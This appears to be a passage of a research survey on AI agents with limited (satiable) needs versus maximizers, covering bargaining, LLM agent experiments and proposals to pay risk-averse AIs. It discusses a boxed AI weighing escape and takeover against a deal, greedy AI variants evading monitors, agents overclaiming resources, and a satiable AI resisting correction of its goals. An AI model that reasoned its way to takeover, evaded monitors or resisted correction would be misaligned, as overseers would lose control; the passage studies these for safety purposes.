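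This is some of the best evidence that a limited need can be enough for restraint, but it is weak. Abdullah X noticed the pattern only after the main analysis, in one small model and 24 sets of needs. The experiment also has no agents with unlimited needs for comparison.

Dividing the capacity in proportion to requests also gives selfish agents a reason to overclaim when there is not enough. If all four agents need 40 units and request 40, each gets 25. If one requests 80 instead, it gets the 40 it needs and the others get 20 each. A satiable agent that understood the rule would therefore exaggerate, even though it had no use for more than 40.

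The caps also led some agents to treat a limit as a target, an effect that Abdullah X had planned to test in all four models. Among selfish agents that needed less than 30 units, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the value of the cap was hidden, and seven were when it was visible. With the total-welfare objective, the number rose from two to 16. The instruction to ask only for what the task needed brought both numbers down to zero. This effect complicates tests of set points in language models, because a number in the prompt may influence a request even if the agent doesn't treat it as a need.

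### Agents that settle for a good enough payoff

Economists and computer scientists have also studied agents that stop looking for a better payoff once they get one that reaches an aspiration level. Such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

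Suppose the players repeat the game, each keeping the same action if their last payoff was at least the aspiration level and switching otherwise. The outcome depends on that level and on how they start.

| Aspiration level | Both start by cooperating | One cooperates, one defects | Both start by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They keep cooperating | Both defect from then on | They keep defecting |
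| 2 | They keep cooperating | Both defect once, then both cooperate | Both cooperate from then on |
| 4 | They alternate between both defecting and both cooperating | Both defect, then they alternate | They alternate between both cooperating and both defecting |

At a level of 2, a payoff of 1 is not enough, so two defectors both switch and find that mutual cooperation gives each of them 3. If one player then defects by mistake, both are cooperating again two rounds later. At a level of 0.5, a payoff of 1 is enough, so two defectors keep defecting. At a level of 4, even the 3 from mutual cooperation is not enough, so the players keep switching and average 2 a round, less than the 3 they would get with a level of 2.

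A player with a fixed aspiration level of 2 is easy to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, the player alternates between payoffs of 0 and 1, while the opponent alternates between 5 and 1. *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (Karandikar and colleagues, 1998) studies players whose aspirations follow their past payoffs, with occasional random disturbances. It proves that two of these players cooperate most of the time in the long run if their aspirations adjust slowly enough.

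*Learning to Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended the approach to games with more players and actions. Its agents usually reached an efficient outcome with one another, without knowing the game's payoffs or seeing what the others did. Against selfish agents, they learned to protect themselves by not cooperating.

An aspiration level is not a set point. It determines when an agent changes its behaviour, and a payoff far above the level is as acceptable as one that just reaches it. A set point determines what the agent values, so it changes the game itself. Suppose the payoffs are units of food that an agent must eat in the same round, and both agents have a set point of 3 with the usual squared penalty. The value to an agent is then:

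| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0 | −9 |
| Agent defects | −4 | −4 |

An agent with a set point below 4 no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, because 5 units are too much for it. An agent with a set point of 5 still does best by defecting, whatever the other agent does.

The set point removes the temptation to cheat, but it doesn't end mutual defection, because an agent that cooperated first would get no food. The aspiration rule with a level of 2 does end mutual defection, because both agents are dissatisfied and switch together, but it gives an agent that has defected successfully no reason to stop.

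The penalty for excess matters because if the agent could throw away the extra two units, it would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator. If it could store them for the next round, it would have a reason to defect again.

### A design that would test the claim

A decisive experiment would give agents with different objectives the same task and change one condition at a time. Suppose agent A can take any number of units from a stock of 40 before agent B, which has a set point of 10, draws from it. Neither gets a reward for cooperating, so whatever A leaves or gives has to come from A's objective.

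*Objective shape.* A's value for food would be linear, logarithmic or a set-point curve with a target of 10. A fourth version would drop the set-point curve's penalty for excess, as Palak's reward does. Before meeting B, each version of A would have to show that it can collect food alone, and those with set points would also have to stop reliably at their targets. Without this check, a failure to share would be as hard to interpret as the trained agents' scores in Food Sharing.

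The experimenter would also vary the effort of taking food, to distinguish a set point from diminishing returns. If the effort per unit fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the logarithmic agent would take all 40 units instead of 19, while the set-point agent would still take about 10.

Tests on language models also need to control for wording, because it affects the models' behaviour so strongly. In one of Rehm's voting experiments, where the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after a sentence about duty to the community, but in only 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. Telling one agent that it needs 10 units and another to get as much as possible might therefore change how considerate they are, as well as how much they need.

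A better comparison would use the same prompt with a set point of either 10 or 40. A's needs are limited in both cases, but at 40 it needs the entire stock. If A leaves 30 units at the lower set point and none at the higher one, the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference. A might still be anchoring on the number, so some versions should state the set point indirectly, for example through the energy that A's tasks use.

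The test would vary abundance, with a stock of 40, 20 or 10 units. With 40 or 20, an A with a set point of 10 should leave enough for B, while an A with a linear objective should leave nothing. With 10, both kinds of A should take everything. If set-point agents still left food then, something other than satiation would have to explain it.

*Storability.* In one condition, food would spoil at the end of each period. In the other, it would keep, and the supply would sometimes fail. If A wanted three periods' food in reserve, as in the earlier example, it would take 10 units to eat and 30 to store, leaving none for B. This may be the most important condition in practice, because money, electricity in batteries and many other resources can be stored.

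*Coupling.* A would either ignore B's drive or add half of it to its own. In some runs B would be able to reach the stock, and in others it would depend on A to bring food. With free, perishable food and a stock of 40, A should behave as follows:

| Agent A | Can B reach the stock? | A leaves | A hands over | B's final shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Set point of 10 | Yes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
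| Set point of 10 | No | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Set point of 10, coupled | No | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The experimenter needs all three measurements. Measuring only leftovers would make the uncoupled set-point agent look more generous than the coupled one, even when B starves. Measuring only transfers would miss cases where B feeds itself from what A leaves. Measuring only B's shortage would show whether B got enough, but not whether A affected the outcome.

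Some runs should have no B, or a B that has already eaten. If A leaves more when B is hungry than it does in these runs, it is responding to B, and the experimenter should look for the reason in A's training or prompt.

The number of independent runs also matters. Suppose B gets enough food in half of the runs with one objective and in three-quarters of the runs with another. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level requires about 55 runs with each objective. For trained agents, each run needs a separately trained pair, since testing one pair 55 times would mostly show what that pair had learned. Cost should not be a serious obstacle with small language models. Abdullah X's whole study, with 5,280 episodes, cost about three dollars in model fees.

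After the simple version, experimenters could test the same objectives in Melting Pot's orchards or GovSim's lake, where the stock regrows and more agents draw on it. They would then set the agents' combined needs below or above the amount that can regrow.

The claim would be in doubt if set-point agents passed the test alone but left B no better fed than linear agents did, even with 40 perishable units within B's reach. If they left B better fed only in that condition, limited needs would help when food is plentiful and perishable. The results would support the broader hope of cooperation only if B also did better when food was scarce or storable, without any coupling that made B's hunger matter to the other agent.

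## Bargaining and competition between satiable agents and maximizers

An agent with limited needs may have to share the world with agents that always want more. This can be easy at first, because the satiable agent asks for so little that the others can give it what it needs without losing much. It becomes harder if the others keep growing until they no longer have to make deals.

### A sure share or a chance of everything

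Suppose an agent can either accept a guaranteed share of some total or take a 50% chance of seizing all of it, getting nothing if it fails. As in the earlier example of a fight over 100 units, a linear agent will refuse anything less than half. Another agent needs only 10% of the total, and the value it gets rises evenly up to that point and then stays level. Seizing everything is worth no more to it than getting 10%, so it should accept any guaranteed share above 5%.

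The agent must also believe that the other side will keep its word. If the agent thinks the chance of this is 51%, it will want 98% of the total if it is linear and 9.8% if it is satiable. If it thinks the chance is below 50%, it will reject any offer in either case, because even a promise of everything is less likely to be kept than the takeover is to succeed.

An agent with limited needs and one open-ended want is not satiable, but it can still settle for a small share of the resources. Suppose a 10% share would meet its needs and give it 90% of its maximum utility. The other 10% comes from the open-ended want and rises linearly with the agent's share of the total. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each agent would accept.

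| Chance of seizing everything | Linear agent | Satiable agent | Agent with both kinds of want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 8% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 9.9% | 90% |

The mixed agent will settle for almost as little as the satiable one until its chance of success passes 91%. Above that, its limited needs no longer restrain it, and the amount it will settle for rises towards the linear agent's. A small open-ended desire is therefore most dangerous in a very powerful agent.

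### Risk aversion as a safety technique

The idea of using such preferences to make AI safer goes back at least to Anna Salamon's 2011 conference talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which presented work she credited mostly to Carl Shulman. She imagined an AI in a box that could either try to escape or cooperate and receive a reward. If it tried to escape, it had an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that its makers would catch it and shut it down.

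Salamon considered AIs that value copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. Such an AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole if a trillionth is enough to make all the copies it wants, but prefers the gamble if it would need the entire universe to make them.

An AI that wanted far more copies than the universe could hold might risk everything to find strange physics that would give it more resources. But Salamon thought such an AI could also be fairly risk-averse, since twice as much of the universe would not let it do twice as many useful experiments.

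In the abstract for the talk *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman makes the broader claim that very different goals all lead to risk aversion over resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. This seems too optimistic. As a simple example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and needs the same amount of metal for each has no such aversion.

Current language models show some risk aversion, but far too little for them to accept a small guaranteed share of the resources instead of gambling for all of them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a risk premium of about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10% to 24%, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral. If a premium of 24% means that a model would give up 24% of a gamble's average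 value for certainty, the model would still need a guaranteed 38% of the total to give up a 50% chance of getting all of it.

Salamon also described the range of AI strength in which deals can work. People don't need a deal with an AI much weaker than they are, and a much stronger AI may be more confident of escaping than of getting its reward. Between those extremes, small promises that people can keep quickly are the easiest to believe. She called for research on "resource-satiable AI designs" but warned against relying on them.

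### Paying AI systems that want little

Forethought developed the idea in 2026 into a proposal for AI companies. They would train AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then pay them for their work. The recommended value curve for an AI with w dollars is

u = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Like the similar curve for food, this one keeps rising toward a ceiling without reaching it, so the AI is not satiable. The ceiling is still enough to make a cheap deal possible. If the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and there is a 51% chance that people keep their promise, it would settle for about $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time.

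The curve is also useful because it makes an AI accept and refuse the same bets regardless of its wealth, whereas a set-point agent's choices depend on how far it is from its target.

The proposal also works with much weaker risk aversion. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be $3.94 million, which could still be good value for a very capable worker. Too much risk aversion would be a problem, because an extremely cautious AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

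Payment could also buy honest effort. Suppose an AI with a 50% chance of taking over could do safety research that would lower that chance to 49%. An AI whose utility is linear in resources would want almost 2% of the universe for doing the research, while one with the recommended utility curve would want $1.99.

Redwood Research starts from whatever an AI already wants. Developers would offer it choices to find an outcome that takes few resources to provide and that it values as highly as, say, a 99% chance of its favorite such outcome. They would then provide the outcome they found after every task, unless they caught the AI undermining their control. For example, an AI that wants a high score could get one regardless of the quality of its work, with perhaps a small bonus for doing well.

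Discovering what an AI wants may be hard. Redwood Research describes two attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, which denied both times that it had hidden preferences of this kind. In one attempt it reluctantly chose a charity donation. Two conversations aren't enough to show whether the denials were accurate.

A satisfied AI may also stop trying. If the prospect of reward keeps a model working after its code has failed ten times, guaranteeing the reward could make it give up sooner. Developers could train it to work harder, but it might then need more to be satisfied. Redwood Research suggests measuring the loss of effort before deciding whether to use the method. This is sensible because people who commented on the proposal disagreed sharply about how large the loss would be.

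Forethought's curve handles losses badly because it is bounded above but not below. Starting with nothing, the AI would turn down a 99% chance of unlimited wealth if the other 1% left it $500 in debt. If it were equally averse to losses in human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny risk of disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining this curve with a goal of maximizing welfare. Squared penalties can also grow without limit, so set-point agents could fail in the same way.

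Perhaps the hardest problem is that developers can train an AI on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether risk aversion carries over to unfamiliar choices. They wrote descriptions of an agent with Forethought's curve and trained four language models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their prompts. Such an agent should choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but should choose a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

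The two Gemma models learned the behaviour almost as well as models given the description in their prompts, while the two Qwen models learned less of it. When the question format changed, the best versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on sample answers. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious in every close case, and all four models shifted towards preferring immediate rewards. The results are encouraging for new kinds of questions, but they don't show what a model would do if it could really seize power.

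### Dividing resources by the Nash solution

An agent that would accept 5% would still rather have 10%, and its partner may be able to give it even more. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose the division. Each agent has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over their fallbacks.

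Suppose a linear agent and a partner have 100 units to divide, and both get nothing if they can't agree.

| Partner's value for x units | Partner gets | Linear agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 50 | 50 |
| Square root: √x | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + x) | 23.1 | 76.9 |
| Rises evenly to 10 units, then stays level | 10 | 90 |
| Set point of 10: −(x − 10)² | 9.4 | 90.6 |

The square-root agent gets a third because it has less to gain from each extra unit. At an even split, moving one unit to the linear agent raises that agent's gain by 2% and lowers the square-root agent's by only 1%, so the product of their gains goes up. Moving more units keeps raising the product until the square-root agent has 33.3 units, where one unit changes each agent's gain by 1.5%.

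Being satiable doesn't always reduce an agent's share. If the partner's value rose at a constant rate until it had 60 units instead of 10, the partner would get 50 units, just as a linear agent would.

Multiplying one agent's utility by ten leaves the Nash solution unchanged, so an agent can't claim more by having more intense desires, as it could if a planner added up the agents' utilities. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers putting utilities on a common scale and maximizing their sum. He prefers the Nash solution because maximizing the sum can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a deal.

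### Gaining value while giving up resources

Treutlein studies agents in parts of the universe that are too far apart to affect each other. If two agents reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will do the same. In his model, two types of agent start with equal resources and can invest them in their own goals or in the other type's. With diminishing returns, both types gain if each invests in both sets of goals. They gain more with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns, because the logarithm flattens faster.

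A similar trade can work when only one party has diminishing returns. Suppose each party controls one region but cares about both. The linear party adds up its shares of the two regions, while the other party adds up the square roots of its shares. Without a trade, each has all of one region and a value of 1.

| | Share of each region after the trade | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
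| Linear party | 63% | 1 | 1.26 |
| Square-root party | 37% | 1 | 1.22 |

In the Nash solution, each party gains more than 20% in value. The square-root party gains because 37% of each region is worth more to it than all of just one. Yet the share of all resources serving its goals falls from 50% to 37%.

A satiable agent that takes 10 of 100 units and leaves 90 to a maximizer has everything it wants, so the split is harmonious by its own standards. Whether it stays satisfied depends on what the maximizer does with the other 90 units.

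Suppose the two agents have to divide another 100 units, and the maximizer has become strong enough to take some of them without a deal. The satiable agent, which values each unit equally up to 10, still gets nothing if the talks fail. If the maximizer could take 80 units or less without a deal, the Nash solution gives the satiable agent its full 10. If the maximizer could take more than 80, the satiable agent gets half of the rest. For example, it gets 2 units if the maximizer could take 96.

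A linear agent with the same fallback would also get 2, so the satiable agent's modest wants don't directly weaken it in this second negotiation. If it made a mistake, the mistake was letting the maximizer gain so much power in between. An agent that looked ahead might use the first negotiation to demand limits on what the maximizer could do with its 90 units, even though it had no use for those units itself.

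An agent that is easily satisfied can also leave the people it represents worse off. If a company could use 50 units but its buying agent is satisfied with 10, the Nash solution gives the other 40 to whoever bargains harder.

### Maximizers that keep growing

Pihlakas accepts that AIs with unlimited goals might gain power and dominate homeostatic ones, because homeostatic agents don't seek as much power. Growth widens the gap quickly. Suppose two agents each have 100 units of productive equipment that yields 10% per period. The satiable agent consumes its yield of 10, while the maximizer reinvests everything. After 25 periods, the maximizer has about 1,083 units and the satiable agent still has 100. The satiable agent's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 8%, even though its needs were met in every period.

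Selection could have the same effect on a whole population. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Some variants leave a share for people and others leave nothing. Those that leave nothing spread unless the expected penalty for doing so is at least as large as the share that the others leave.

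For example, suppose the considerate variants leave 20% of their resources. If monitors catch greedy variants 60% of the time and take half of what they have, the expected penalty is 30%, so greedy variants do worse than considerate ones. If they catch them only 30% of the time, the expected penalty is 15% and the greedy variants spread.

The outcome is more fragile when the monitors come from the same population, because each greedy variant replaces an honest monitor. If monitors would catch 60% of greedy variants in an otherwise honest population, greedy variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

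Mohseni's variants differ in how much they care about people, but a satiable agent could face the same pressure. If it uses 10 of every 100 units within its reach and leaves 90, greedy variants would need to face an expected penalty of 90% to lose their advantage. More restrained agents need stronger enforcement against greedy variants.

This assumes that the agents with the most resources multiply fastest. Companies might instead copy whichever agents are cheap to run and easy to work with, which could favour satiable ones. Mohseni's definition of a penalty allows for this, since it includes losses when developers retire a variant or customers abandon it.

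### Satiable AI and people

Mohseni's main argument is that cooperation between people and AI can't last once AI no longer needs people and people can no longer seriously harm it. Bargaining then guarantees people only what they would get without a deal, which may be worse than what they had before AI. Some economists and AI executives hope that the two will keep cooperating because each will need the other.

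After that point, people do well only if the AI cares about them. Let k be the value to the AI's own goal of one more unit of resources. Let m be the value of one more unit to people when they are just as well off as they were before AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight it must put on people's welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

k/(k + m)

The AI needs a weight of 0.5 if k and m are equal, and 0.99 if k is 99 times as large as m. Mohseni assumes that when goals are insatiable, k grows without limit compared with m as the AI becomes more capable, so the AI has to be almost perfectly aligned with people.

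Mohseni notes that the assumption fails if the AI's goals are satiable. The weight that the AI must give to people then stops rising at some level below 1. By the same formula, if people's share came out of resources that the AI had no use for, k would be zero and even a very slight concern for people would be enough. This is a strong argument for giving a powerful AI limited goals, because developers could then align it much less precisely.

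People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and limited goals do not make this free. An AI with a bounded goal still wants to achieve it, and people who can correct the AI may stop it from doing so. In this version of the model, the required weight is

r·g/(r·g + c)

where r is the probability that people use full control to correct the AI, g is the value between 0 and 1 that it gets from its goal, and c is how much people value control. If g is 1 and c is 0.5, the AI needs a weight of 0.5 when r is 0.5 and 0.64 when r is 0.9. More effective oversight therefore gives the AI more reason to resist. The requirement doesn't grow with the AI's capability, but a satiable AI could leave people plenty of food and energy and still refuse to let them change its goals.

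### Pushing an agent away from its set point

Pihlakas also warns that others could manipulate a homeostatic agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range, or by creating a danger that it is compelled to prevent. A squared penalty makes such manipulation easy.

Suppose an agent with a set point of 10 units of food has 100 gold coins, which it values at ln(1 + coins), or 4.6 in total. If a rival cuts its food supply to 5 units, a sixth unit is worth 9 to it, so it would give up all its gold for that unit. A linear agent that valued food and coins equally would pay at most one coin.

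A rival can also gain resources without making threats, by pretending to need them. Pihlakas acknowledges that homeostatic systems could cooperate more than is good for them.

Forethought argues that an outsider usually can't bribe a risk-averse AI by offering more than its developers do, because the AI cares about how likely it is to get paid and hardly at all about large sums. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the universe from a stranger. Risk aversion does not protect against threats, however, since the same AI would go to great lengths to avoid a loss.

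### What a middle stance would need

Pihlakas replies with the hope that a well-calibrated agent could stay cooperative without being naively altruistic, but leaves open how to calibrate it. The agent would need some way to respond to exploitation, and its limited needs make that harder.

An agent can respond to theft by retaliating. Suppose the agent is at its set point of 10 and a rival takes one unit of its food each period, lowering the agent's utility by 1 each time. If retaliating would lower its utility by 4, the agent should tolerate any single theft. Over ten periods, though, it loses 10, so it would do better to retaliate at once if that ended the thefts. To see this, it has to recognize the thief and look several periods ahead. It also helps if the rival knows in advance that the agent will retaliate.

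A homeostatic agent with more food than its set point has no reason to stop a rival from taking the surplus, because it is better off without the extra food. The rival can then use that food to become stronger. To resist, the agent would need another objective that made it care who got the surplus.

Reserves would make it harder to force the agent to give in by cutting off its resources, but it may need ever larger reserves if its rival keeps growing. Suppose the agent needs defences worth 10% of what the maximizer has. It needs 10 units at first and 108 after 25 periods of the growth described earlier, which is more than its entire stock of equipment. An agent that keeps up this way has to accumulate almost as much as a maximizer would, leaving less for everyone else.

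Outside enforcement avoids this arms race. A satiable agent can safely stay small if someone else reliably punishes theft and limits how much power any agent can build up. Enforcement seems the most promising basis for a middle stance, although the enforcer has to remain stronger than the largest maximizer. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch and making commitments while people can still halt the development of more capable AI. If the monitors are also satiable, their designers need to give them a reason to act when their own needs are met.
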